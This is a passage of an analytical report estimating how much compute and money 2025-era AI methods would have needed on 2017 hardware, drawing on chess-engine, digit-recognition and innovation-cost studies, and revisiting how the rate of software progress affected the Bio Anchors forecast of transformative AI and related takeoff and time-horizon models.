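Nobody had trained such a model to check. The estimate multiplies the savings from six kinds of improvement:

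| Improvement | Typical estimate |
|---|---|
| Better Transformer design and training settings | 2.5 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's unpublished improvements | 3.5 |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.0 |
| Better data | 2.2 |
| More efficient use of hardware | 2.5 |

The first five reduce the number of FLOP, and the sixth reduces only the chip time needed to carry them out. This is why the hardware figure is about 2.4 times the compute figure. (Both totals come from sampling a range of values for each row, so they are somewhat higher than the products of the numbers in the table.)

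Neither figure accounts for the faster chips of 2024. A cluster of 1,264 H100s has the same total rated speed as GPT-3's 10,000 V100s. The estimate implies that this H100 cluster could do the job in about 51 minutes.

A 170-fold saving over four years is about 3.6-fold a year, a little faster than the rate Ho and colleagues found. But the largest factor in the table is a guess about methods that OpenAI had never published, and without it the saving would be only about 50-fold. Multiplying separate gains may also overstate the saving, since Gundlach and colleagues found that such gains overlap. Each factor is therefore meant to count only what a method adds to the ones before it. The table also uses lower values than some published figures. One comparison found that the improved Transformer needed about 6 times less compute, but only for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the table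 uses 2.5.

Because the estimate excludes training on the outputs of stronger models, it is more relevant to 2017 than most catch-up comparisons. It covers four years of progress and does not include the methods developers have found since.

### A digit reader from 1989

In 2022, Karpathy had tried to repeat a much older result, a small network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters. Training it took three days on a workstation, with 23 passes through 7,291 images. It misread 102 of the 2,007 test images.

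Karpathy first rebuilt the network without changes. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from a later collection, MNIST, to the same size. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original, and misread 82 images.

He then added later methods while keeping the training images and the approximate size of the network the same. Changing the measure of error that training minimizes and switching to the AdamW optimizer reduced the number of mistakes to 72. Shifting the images slightly between passes, so that the network never trained on quite the same ones, reduced the number to 43. Dropout and a simpler activation function reduced it to 32. In total, methods from 33 years of research cut the number of mistakes by about 60%.

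These methods needed 80 passes over the images instead of 23, so the improved network would have taken almost 12 days to train in 1989. Karpathy measured how much the methods improved the result but didn't measure how much compute they would save in reaching the original result, so his experiment gives no compute-equivalent gain and no earlier date at which that result could have been reached.

More data would have helped too. With about seven times as many images and more passes over them, the original methods made 54 mistakes and the newer ones made 24. Karpathy concluded that further progress in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. Some of the best-known later inventions, such as residual connections, mainly help with much larger networks, so they would have been of little use in 1989.

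### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess offers the closest thing to a test of when later methods would first have worked on earlier machines. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 specialized chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level when running a modern program, Stockfish 8.

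A chess program of this kind chooses a move by searching possible future positions. Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search, while keeping memory fixed. He had it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs, and calculated its Elo rating, which measures strength from the results of games. He then converted search speeds into processor speeds and found that Stockfish would match Kasparov's 2850 rating on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. He estimated the newer program's greatest advantage at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

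The date depends heavily on that conversion. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke instead used measurements of Stockfish's actual speed on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. The chess programs people actually had on their PCs reached the same level around 2006, so better methods would have brought that date forward by about nine years.

His published numbers seem to allow an earlier date than 1997. Stockfish was rated 2802 when it searched about 68,000 positions per move and 2977 when it searched about 137,000, so Kasparov's level lies between those ratings. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search about 6,200 positions per second, so it would have needed 11 to 22 seconds per move. The games behind Stockfish's baseline rating allowed 22.5 seconds. Both versions of the test support a gap of roughly a decade better than they support any exact year.

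The value of more compute also varied greatly with the starting point. Stockfish lost only 14 points when its search was halved from 17.5 million positions per move, but 335 when it was halved from about 8,500. Even a good program can't do much on a very slow machine, and Hippke found that the newer program's advantage shrank on computers older than those of the early 1990s.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran the opposite test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well in short games, so the program's efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. Hippke attributes 50–70% of the improvement in Elo to better programs and the rest to better hardware.

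He also ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could not tell how much stronger it was. Even in chess, researchers can measure a gap directly only if the weaker side sometimes wins or draws.

Chess still has large advantages over language for this kind of test. Elo puts programs from different decades on one scale, and researchers can produce as many new games as they need. The traditional programs that Hippke tested also need no training run, because their knowledge is written into the code and stays the same on a slower computer. A language model gets its knowledge from training, so a finished 2025 model running on a 2017 machine would still benefit from all the compute used to train it.

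Neural chess programs have the same problem. Hippke found that one of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to play at the same level on an old processor. That comparison leaves out the training, which was done on modern machines.

Even for Stockfish, the test leaves out the compute that went into developing the program. Its developers check changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1994. A programmer given the finished code that year could have beaten Kasparov with a desktop computer, but would have needed many more computers to find out which ideas worked if they had to write it themselves.

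## What a 2025 model would have cost in 2017, and how many years the methods were worth

Someone in 2017 with the methods and training text behind a 2025 language model would still have had to train it on 2017 chips. The cost is fairly easy to estimate.

Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson made this kind of estimate for three other dates in MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026). They took about 10²⁶ FLOP as the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and they assumed that the developer already had the right methods and enough text. Their costs are in 2026 dollars:

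| Machine | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| ENIAC (1946) | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan (2012) | $12 billion |
| Rented H100 chips (2026) | $105 million |

ENIAC was the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer, and Titan was the largest supercomputer of its time. For each, Brown and Fogelson divided the total cost of building the machine and powering it over its working life by the number of operations it could do in that time. Titan would have done about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in seven years at a quarter of its rated speed, so the job would have needed 67 Titans for their entire working lives.

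The 2026 figure needs only three inputs. An H100 has a rated speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, a training run achieves about 40% of that, and renting the chip costs about $1.50 an hour:

chip-hours = 10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million

cost = 70 million × $1.50 ≈ $105 million

That is about 8,000 chip-years. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need 29,000 chips.

The fall in cost since 2012 is partly due to a change to less precise arithmetic. Titan's rating is for 64-bit numbers, while the H100's is for the 16-bit numbers that developers use for training. For example, *Summit Architecture Overview* (Atchley, 2018) lists the 2018 supercomputer Summit's peak as 200 quadrillion operations per second in 64-bit and 3,300 quadrillion in 16-bit.

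### The same run on 2017 chips

The best chip for training in late 2017 was Nvidia's V100. Nvidia rated it at 125 trillion FLOP per second for the 16-bit matrix calculations that take up most of a training run. Feldman (2017) reported in *Amazon is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances* that Amazon was the first public cloud provider to offer the chip, in October 2017. Amazon charged $3.06 an hour per chip, according to ServeTheHome's *Amazon AWS EC2 P3 Instances with NVIDIA Tesla V100*.

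With these inputs and the same 40% utilization, the run takes 556 million chip-hours and costs $1.7 billion. But 40% is generous for 2017. The run that trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s, described earlier, works out to only about 20% of the chips' rated speed, and Megatron-LM reached 30% in 2019. The table gives the cost in 2017 dollars at all three levels:

| Share of rated speed | Chip-years | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Rental cost |
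|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63,000 | 231,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 30% | 85,000 | 309,000 | $2.3 billion |
| 20% | 127,000 | 463,000 | $3.4 billion |

Amazon also offered eight V100s for a year at $136,601, paid in advance, or $1.95 an hour per chip. At that price and 40% utilization, 63,000 chips could do the job in a year for about $1.1 billion.

Buying enough chips to finish in 100 days would have cost more, though the buyer would have kept the machines. The Next Platform puts the price of Nvidia's DGX-1 server with eight V100s at $149,000 and estimates that each chip accounted for about $13,000 of that. At 40% utilization, the run would have needed 29,000 of these servers, which would have cost $4.3 billion before buildings, power and networks.

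At hourly rental prices, the job cost 16 times as much in 2017 as in 2026, before adjusting for inflation, because the H100 is about eight times as fast as the V100 and costs half as much to rent. The comparison slightly favors 2026, because the V100 was brand new in 2017 and the H100 is now an older chip that many companies rent out, but using a newer chip would widen the gap. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely improved between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation. By late 2025 the GB300 offered 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

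The cost also depends on the month, because Nvidia didn't unveil the V100 until May 2017. A developer starting in January would have had to use its predecessor, the P100. The Next Platform reports that a server with eight V100s had nearly five times the 16-bit speed of one with eight P100s, and Feldman gives a threefold advantage for real training. The P100 server cost $129,000, so the January developer would have paid roughly 2.6 to 4.3 times as much for the same work.

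### Whether enough chips existed

No one could have bought 231,000 V100s in 2017, because too few existed. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips of that generation in use at the end of the year had a combined speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 10,400 V100s. Including the previous generation roughly doubles the total. If every chip of both generations had been used only for this run, at 40% of its rated speed, it would have taken 2.8 years.

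By the same estimates, the world had enough V100s for a 100-day run by the spring of 2019. At 20% utilization, it would have had enough in early 2020. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI's series includes V100-generation chips in the first quarter of 2017, before Nvidia had announced them.

Summit contained 27,648 V100s, which by this estimate is more than twice as many as existed at the end of 2017. Summit alone would have needed 2.3 years to do the run.

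The chips for a 100-day run would have cost about $3 billion at The Next Platform's price, more than the $1.93 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2018 Results* reports for the year to January 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that the new chips were in limited supply and that Nvidia had made gamers wait so that data centers could have them first. A guaranteed order of this size might have led Nvidia to expand production, but probably not within a few months.

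Connecting the chips would have been harder than giving them enough memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory doubled only about every 3.3 years. A cluster of old chips therefore tends to have more total memory than a cluster of new chips with the same total speed. But it also has many more chips, which must constantly exchange results. Amazon's eight-chip servers had a network connection of 25 gigabits per second, while Nvidia's DGX-1 could have four of 100 gigabits per second each. A developer who rented ordinary cloud servers might not have reached even 20% utilization.

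### How far this was from the runs of 2017

The largest training run of 2017 in OpenAI's survey was for AlphaGo Zero. It used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly 700 times as large. AlphaGo Zero was also unusual, because most of its compute went into playing games to generate training data. The largest language system in the survey, Google's neural translation system, used about 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the original Transformer used about a thousandth of that.

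OpenAI believed in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware that cost "single digit millions of dollars" to buy. Servers worth $4.3 billion would have cost at least several hundred times as much.

The gap is much smaller for other models of 2025. The costs below assume 40% utilization and Amazon's hourly price:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | V100s for 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
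| Claude Opus, as estimated by Brown and Fogelson | 10²⁶ | 231,000 | $1.7 billion |
| A DeepSeek model from September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 8,800 | $65 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 × 10²³ | 700 | $5 million |

With the right methods and data, a wealthy laboratory could have trained gpt-oss-20b in 2017 with about twice the compute that went into AlphaGo Zero. The DeepSeek model would have required most of the V100s then in existence. Both comparisons cover only the final run, not experiments, failed runs or any larger models that helped produce the training data.

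### Waiting for more compute instead of better methods

The opposite case is a world in which methods stopped improving in 2017. Developers would then have had to make up for the missing improvements with more compute. If the 2017 methods need G times as much compute as the 2025 methods, and training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait after 2025 is

delay = log G / log g

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). The estimates of software progress described earlier include roughly 2-fold a year from controlled experiments, 3-fold from published language-model results, and Epoch AI's guess of 10-fold for pretraining and post-training together. Combining them gives the table below, which is an original calculation and not a published estimate:

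| Software gain per year | Gain over eight years | Training compute with 2017 methods (FLOP) | Cost at 2026 prices | Delay at 4.1-fold compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | $27 billion | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 6,561 | 6.6 × 10²⁹ | $690 billion | 6.2 years |
| 10 | 100 million | 10³⁴ | $10,500 trillion | 13.1 years |

So the 2025 model would have arrived in about 2029, 2031 or 2038. If software had improved 4.1-fold a year, as fast as training compute grew, the delay would have been eight years.

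Using old chips as well as old methods would have multiplied the cost again. At the V100's hourly price and 40% utilization, the three runs would have cost about $435 billion, $11 trillion and $170,000 trillion.

The delays differ much less than the costs because compute was growing so quickly. A 390,000-fold difference in required compute becomes a difference of nine years. But these delays assume that developers spend more each year, and the last row requires an implausible amount. Even if chips became 1.49 times as cost-effective each year during the wait, the final run would cost about $57 trillion. Brown and Fogelson calculate that spending on training would exceed world economic output by 2040 if current growth continued, and they don't think it can. The 13-year delay at 10-fold a year is therefore too short, and developers with frozen methods would more realistically have needed a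 very long time to reach the 2025 model.

They would also have run out of text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, even a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 290 trillion tokens, but the web crawls from before 2017 contain about 11 trillion after cleaning.

### Starting from an LSTM or a Transformer

The delay also depends on whether "the methods of 2017" means an LSTM or the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold gain by 2023 is measured from the LSTM and equals 5.8 years of compute growth. The gain measured from the Transformer is a little under 10-fold, which equals only 1.6 years.

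The same adjustment applies to the table. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer gave a 9.6-fold gain in a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the 6,561-fold gain by 9.6 shortens the delay from 6.2 years to 4.6. Dividing it instead by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the Transformer, 352, shortens the delay to 2.1 years. The second calculation combines two studies with very different methods, so it only roughly indicates how much depends on this one invention.

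The Transformer's advantage also grows with compute, which a constant multiplier doesn't show. Epoch AI interprets the first version of the LSTM experiments as showing a 6.3-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶, equivalent to 1.3 and 2.3 years of compute growth. In the revised curves, the advantage is 77-fold at the typical compute of 2017 and 352-fold at that of 2023, or 3.1 and 4.2 years.

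Frontier runs in 2025 were much larger. If the advantage kept growing at the rate implied by those last two figures, it would reach about 1,750-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is worth 5.3 years. This estimate extends the trend almost four orders of magnitude beyond an extrapolation that was already very long, so the number itself is not very reliable. It does show that applying the gain measured in small models to a frontier run underestimates the compute an LSTM would have needed.

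Without the Transformer, developers in 2025 would lose an advantage measured at 10²⁶ FLOP, about five years by the extrapolation above. It was worth about three years to developers in 2017, because they could use it only at the scale they could afford. If most improvements depend on scale in this way, having later methods would have advanced the field in 2017 by fewer years than lacking them would have set it back in 2025.

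### Whether ideas and data follow compute

All of these calculations change one input and hold the others fixed. But with more compute in 2010, researchers would probably have had better methods by 2017, and if methods had stopped improving, people might have spent less on chips.

Brown and Fogelson argue that methods and data largely follow compute. Many of the basic ideas are old. Claude Shannon worked on predicting English text statistically in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, in 1957. Researchers discovered versions of backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a deep network's parameters, several times before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. In 1990 Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers were keeping neural networks small.

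Brown and Fogelson think that with faster machines, impressive results would have come sooner, shown which directions were promising, and attracted researchers and investment. Data also depends on hardware. The web's text exists only because billions of people could afford computers, and turning printed books into usable text takes software that improves with compute.

One of their supporting figures is wrong. They say cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, but their own costs imply 719 billion-fold. They conclude that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as compute investment between 1946 and 2012, but with the correction it grew less than twice as much.

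This doesn't weaken the main argument about that period. Brown and Fogelson seem to measure investment by the compute used in notable training runs. If that compute grew only about as fast as hardware efficiency, developers were spending roughly the same amount of money throughout, and the growth came from better hardware. OpenAI's survey supports this, since it found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, close to Moore's law.

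The argument is weaker for the years after 2012. Brown and Fogelson consider a $12 billion training run on Titans hypothetically feasible for a government or a very large company. By late 2017 the price was a fraction of that, and the smaller models of 2025 would have cost no more than an expensive research project. Nobody trained one, because nobody had the methods or a strong reason to expect such results. By then, missing knowledge was a bigger obstacle than the price of compute, at least for a model like gpt-oss-20b. The remaining question is whether researchers could have acquired that knowledge on the machines they had.

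### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

The last column below is a new calculation of what the same number of operations would have cost on rented V100s in late 2017, assuming 40% utilization. Small experiments often have lower utilization, so the real bills would have been higher.

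| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) | Cost on V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $680 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $1,600 |
| FlashAttention, a faster attention program | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $11,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $1.8 million |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $2.0 million |
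| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $6.5 million |

Multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead, took the most compute of the 36 innovations. Only three used more than AlphaGo Zero did in 2017, and one of those used only slightly more. The published experiments for all 36 total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.5% of a single 10²⁶ FLOP run, and would have cost around $25 million on V100s.

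Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute. Several of these spread a training run over many chips without changing its results, so researchers could test them in a few training steps, but only if they had the chips. The most demanding used hardware capable of 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 3,800 V100s. That was a large share of the world's supply in 2017 but a small part of the Summit supercomputer a year later.

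Barnett studied whether governments could slow the improvement of methods by limiting compute. He found that capping experiments at GPT-2's training compute, or at the speed of eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Eight H100s are about as fast as 64 V100s, which would have filled eight DGX-1 servers costing $1.2 million in total. Any large technology company could have afforded that in 2017, though many university departments could not.

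These costs understate what the discoveries took. Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and the earlier work each paper built on. Many innovations also needed later tests at larger scale before anyone would risk an expensive run on them. Nobody knows how large these omissions are. If the full research effort took 100 times as much compute, the $25 million becomes $2.5 billion, more than the final training run in the cheapest 2017 case. The list also stops before reasoning models and excludes whatever the leading companies kept secret.

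### The case for earlier discovery, and against it

Even with those omissions, the costs suggest that researchers in 2017 had enough compute to try most of these ideas one at a time. An ordinary laboratory could have afforded a $1,600 experiment on word order or an $11,000 one on attention. Some of the later methods also came from people with very little hardware, such as the speedrun contributor who said ideas were the bottleneck.

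Barnett adds that researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps found different improvements that suited smaller models. His totals are therefore not minimum requirements either.

The argument against this is that an affordable experiment is useful only if someone has a reason to run it and can recognize a good result. Finding the Chinchilla scaling laws would have cost $1.8 million in 2017, about 2,600 times as much as all the published experiments for the Transformer. Few people would have approved spending that much to learn how to divide compute between parameters and text, and a study as small as the Transformer experiments might have missed the answer. GPT-4, which prompted OpenAI's work on reasoning models, used far more compute than any experiment on Barnett's list.

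Barnett found that, among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). By his figures, the performance a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on each discovery. Perhaps the easy discoveries had run out and the remaining ones needed bigger experiments, or perhaps researchers used more compute because their employers had bought more. Compute use in the papers rises with the speed of the available hardware, which fits the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first.

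The evidence suggests that improvements that also work in small models, such as better optimizers, word-order encodings and text filters, could have been discovered earlier. A well-funded group convinced in 2012 that language models were worth scaling could probably have found many of them years sooner. The evidence is much less convincing for balancing parameters against text, keeping very large runs stable, and reasoning training, where researchers learned what to work on from large models that already existed. It doesn't establish how many years sooner any of these methods could have been found. More hardware also can't entirely remove the delay between discoveries, because researchers usually have to absorb one result before they can think of the next.

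### Which inputs matter most

The choice of model has by far the largest effect on the cost of using 2025 methods on 2017 machines. Replacing the 10²⁶ FLOP run with gpt-oss-20b cuts the cost by a factor of about 300. Starting in January with P100s instead of in the autumn with V100s raises it by a factor of up to 4.3. Utilization changes the cost by a factor of two, and Amazon's discount for a year's rental changes it by less. A cost estimate for "a 2025 model" therefore means little unless it specifies the model's training compute.

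The estimate for 2017 methods on later machines depends most on the rate of software progress, and next on how fast training compute can keep growing. Epoch AI reports several rates of compute growth besides the 4.1-fold one. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but much of that was catching up with larger systems in other fields. After language models caught up, around 2020, training compute for the largest ones grew about 5-fold a year.

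Growth could also be slower than 4.1-fold. Epoch AI found that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. If spending stopped growing altogether, only better chips would help, at 1.49-fold a year on recent trends. The delays in years are:

| Growth in training compute per year | Software gain of 2 per year | Software gain of 3 per year | Software gain of 10 per year |
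|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| 4.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| 2.5 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.49 | 13.9 | 22.0 | 46.2 |

The first row is the least plausible for a wait that begins in 2025, because language models were no longer catching up. The last row is too pessimistic for the start of the wait, since developers were still increasing their budgets quickly. But budget growth would slow to much nearer the last row once a run cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and this would lengthen the delay most in the cases where software had improved fastest.

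## Bio Anchors: a forecast that depended on the rate of software progress

A forecaster can use the same arithmetic to estimate when some future capability will arrive, by guessing how much effective compute it needs and assuming rates of growth. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors for short. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on the risks of AI. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

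Cotra's median date was around 2050. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of the premises were impressively accurate but the conclusion was about twenty years too late, and attributes the error mainly to the assumed rate of software progress.

### How the forecast worked

The model has two parts, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains. The first is the training compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, and the second is the year when a developer could obtain that much compute.

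Nobody knew how much compute was required, so Cotra estimated it from biology. One of her anchors is the calculation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, and another is the calculation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Others are based on training a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain. For these, the compute needed depends on how long the network must run before its success can be judged, which could be seconds or years. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution, reserving 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

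For the other half, she projected three growth rates. If they are constant, the effective compute available in year t is

C₂₀₂₀ × (s × p × a)^(t − 2020)

where C₂₀₂₀ is the largest training run of 2020 and s, p and a are the yearly growth in spending, hardware price-performance and software. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is the share of the distribution that lies below this amount.

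| Input | Cotra's assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years up to a limit | 1.41 |
| Price-performance | Doubling about every two and a half years | 1.32 |
| Software | 30% a year | 1.3 |

Together these rates give 2.4-fold growth a year. Later accounts differ slightly on the median date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2050, and Alexander gives 2053.

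### Where the 30% came from

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, whose 16-month halving time equals a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She also cited their figures for commercial optimization programs. On fixed hardware, the time these programs needed to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. The only other systematic study she knew of covered six fields, mostly before the rise of deep learning. She relied on a colleague's summary of it, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

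She then chose a slower rate than most of this evidence suggested, because researchers had been working directly on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, and nobody could test a method on transformative AI. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. A gain of 30% a year halves the required compute every 32 months, which is half the rate for AlexNet.

These were sensible reasons for caution, but the measured rate was higher. Alexander's figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card, which uses Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections. They show effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in training compute with a 3-fold gain from software.

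Alexander explains the error by saying that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then, while the best AI models face hard ones. That fits Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that the choice of target could change the estimated rate about tenfold. But the choice of target explains only part of the error, because Cotra also applied a discount that lowered the rate further.

Alexander considers Cotra's forecasts for spending and price-performance quite close, but they imply that training compute would grow only 1.87-fold a year, about half the measured rate. She left out the growing length of training runs, which probably accounts for much of the difference. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating software progress accounts for 56% of the shortfall in effective compute, and underestimating training compute accounts for the rest. With Epoch AI's more recent figure of 5-fold annual growth in training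 compute since 2020, software's share falls to just under half. Software was the largest single error, but correcting it alone would not have fixed the forecast.

### What the error did to the date

Suppose that transformative AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest run of 2020. This single number stands in for Cotra's whole distribution, and it roughly reproduces her median. The time needed to close the gap is

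years = 12 / log₁₀(growth in training compute × software gain)

Cotra's rates give 12 / log₁₀(1.87 × 1.3), or about 31 years. The table shows the resulting dates for several rates of software progress:

| Software gain per year | Where the rate comes from | With Cotra's compute growth (1.87) | With measured compute growth (3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Cotra's assumption | 2051 | 2038 |
| 1.7 | AlexNet, without her discount | 2044 | 2035 |
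| 2 | Upper end of the controlled experiments | 2041 | 2034 |
| 3 | Published language-model results | 2036 | 2032 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's guess, including post-training | 2029 | 2028 |

Changing only the software rate from 1.3 to 3 brings the date forward by 15 years. About seven of those years come from Cotra's discount and eight from the difference between AlexNet and language models. Correcting only training compute brings the date forward by 13 years. Correcting both brings it forward by nearly 20 years, less than the 28-year sum of the separate effects, because each correction leaves a smaller gap for the other to close.

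The faster rates also make the forecast less sensitive to its most speculative input, the amount of compute that transformative AI requires. If the true requirement is ten times higher than Cotra thought, transformative AI arrives 2.6 years later at her rates of progress, but only one year later at the measured rates.

The 3-fold rate is an imperfect replacement. It matches Ho and colleagues' estimate, which covers the arrival of the Transformer. Cotra asked how much methods would improve on those of 2020, which already included the Transformer. Measured from a 2017 Transformer, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for average only about 1.5-fold a year, excluding gains from better data. Neither figure includes the gain from reasoning training, so the correct rate for this forecast could be well below or well above 3-fold a year.

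### Forecasts in which AI helps with the research

Bio Anchors treats software progress as a trend that continues at its own pace. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, instead models AI systems gradually taking over the work of improving AI. It centers on the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that closing that gap takes 10,000 times more effective compute.

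Without any help from AI, that would take 10.4 years at Cotra's rates and 3.9 years at 10.7-fold a year. Davidson's model shortens the time further because AI systems that can already do some of the work help improve both software and chips. Adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander. But Davidson kept a low estimate of software progress, so much of the original error remained.

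Forecasters have since tried other ways to estimate the requirement. One of Epoch AI's models extrapolates a scaling law instead of using biology, and counts transformative AI as achieved once effective compute exceeds the resulting estimate. Epoch AI calls these estimates illustrative and highly speculative. The AI Futures model, from December 2025, uses the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate coding. In this model, effective compute is closer to a general measure of capability than to a literal count of operations.

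The definition matters more as forecasts extend further ahead. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters how much more compute the older methods would need if a team had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Hernandez and Brown allowed only some tuning. In three months, a good team could make old methods work considerably better on a much larger run, which would lower the measured software gain.

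### If compute grows more slowly

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) linked software progress to compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the time horizon, and F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.
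- C is training compute and A is the software multiplier.
- E is the compute that researchers use for experiments.
- λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new improvements become to find.

The second equation makes progress in methods depend on experiments. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate g, then

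growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute alone. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, because developers train smaller models than they otherwise would and also discover fewer improvements.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.454 from models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same. If experimental compute also grows tenfold and methods have time to catch up, the time horizon becomes 7.7 times as long.

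They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. On those projections, an AI system that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that can do so with 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had also expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, partly offset by more investment in algorithms.

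The evidence for a constant γ comes from only two model families. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude, but the curve flattened slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

Their framework also gives a separate estimate of software progress, 3.5-fold a year. This includes post-training and is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining. But the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, so the estimate does little to narrow the dispute.

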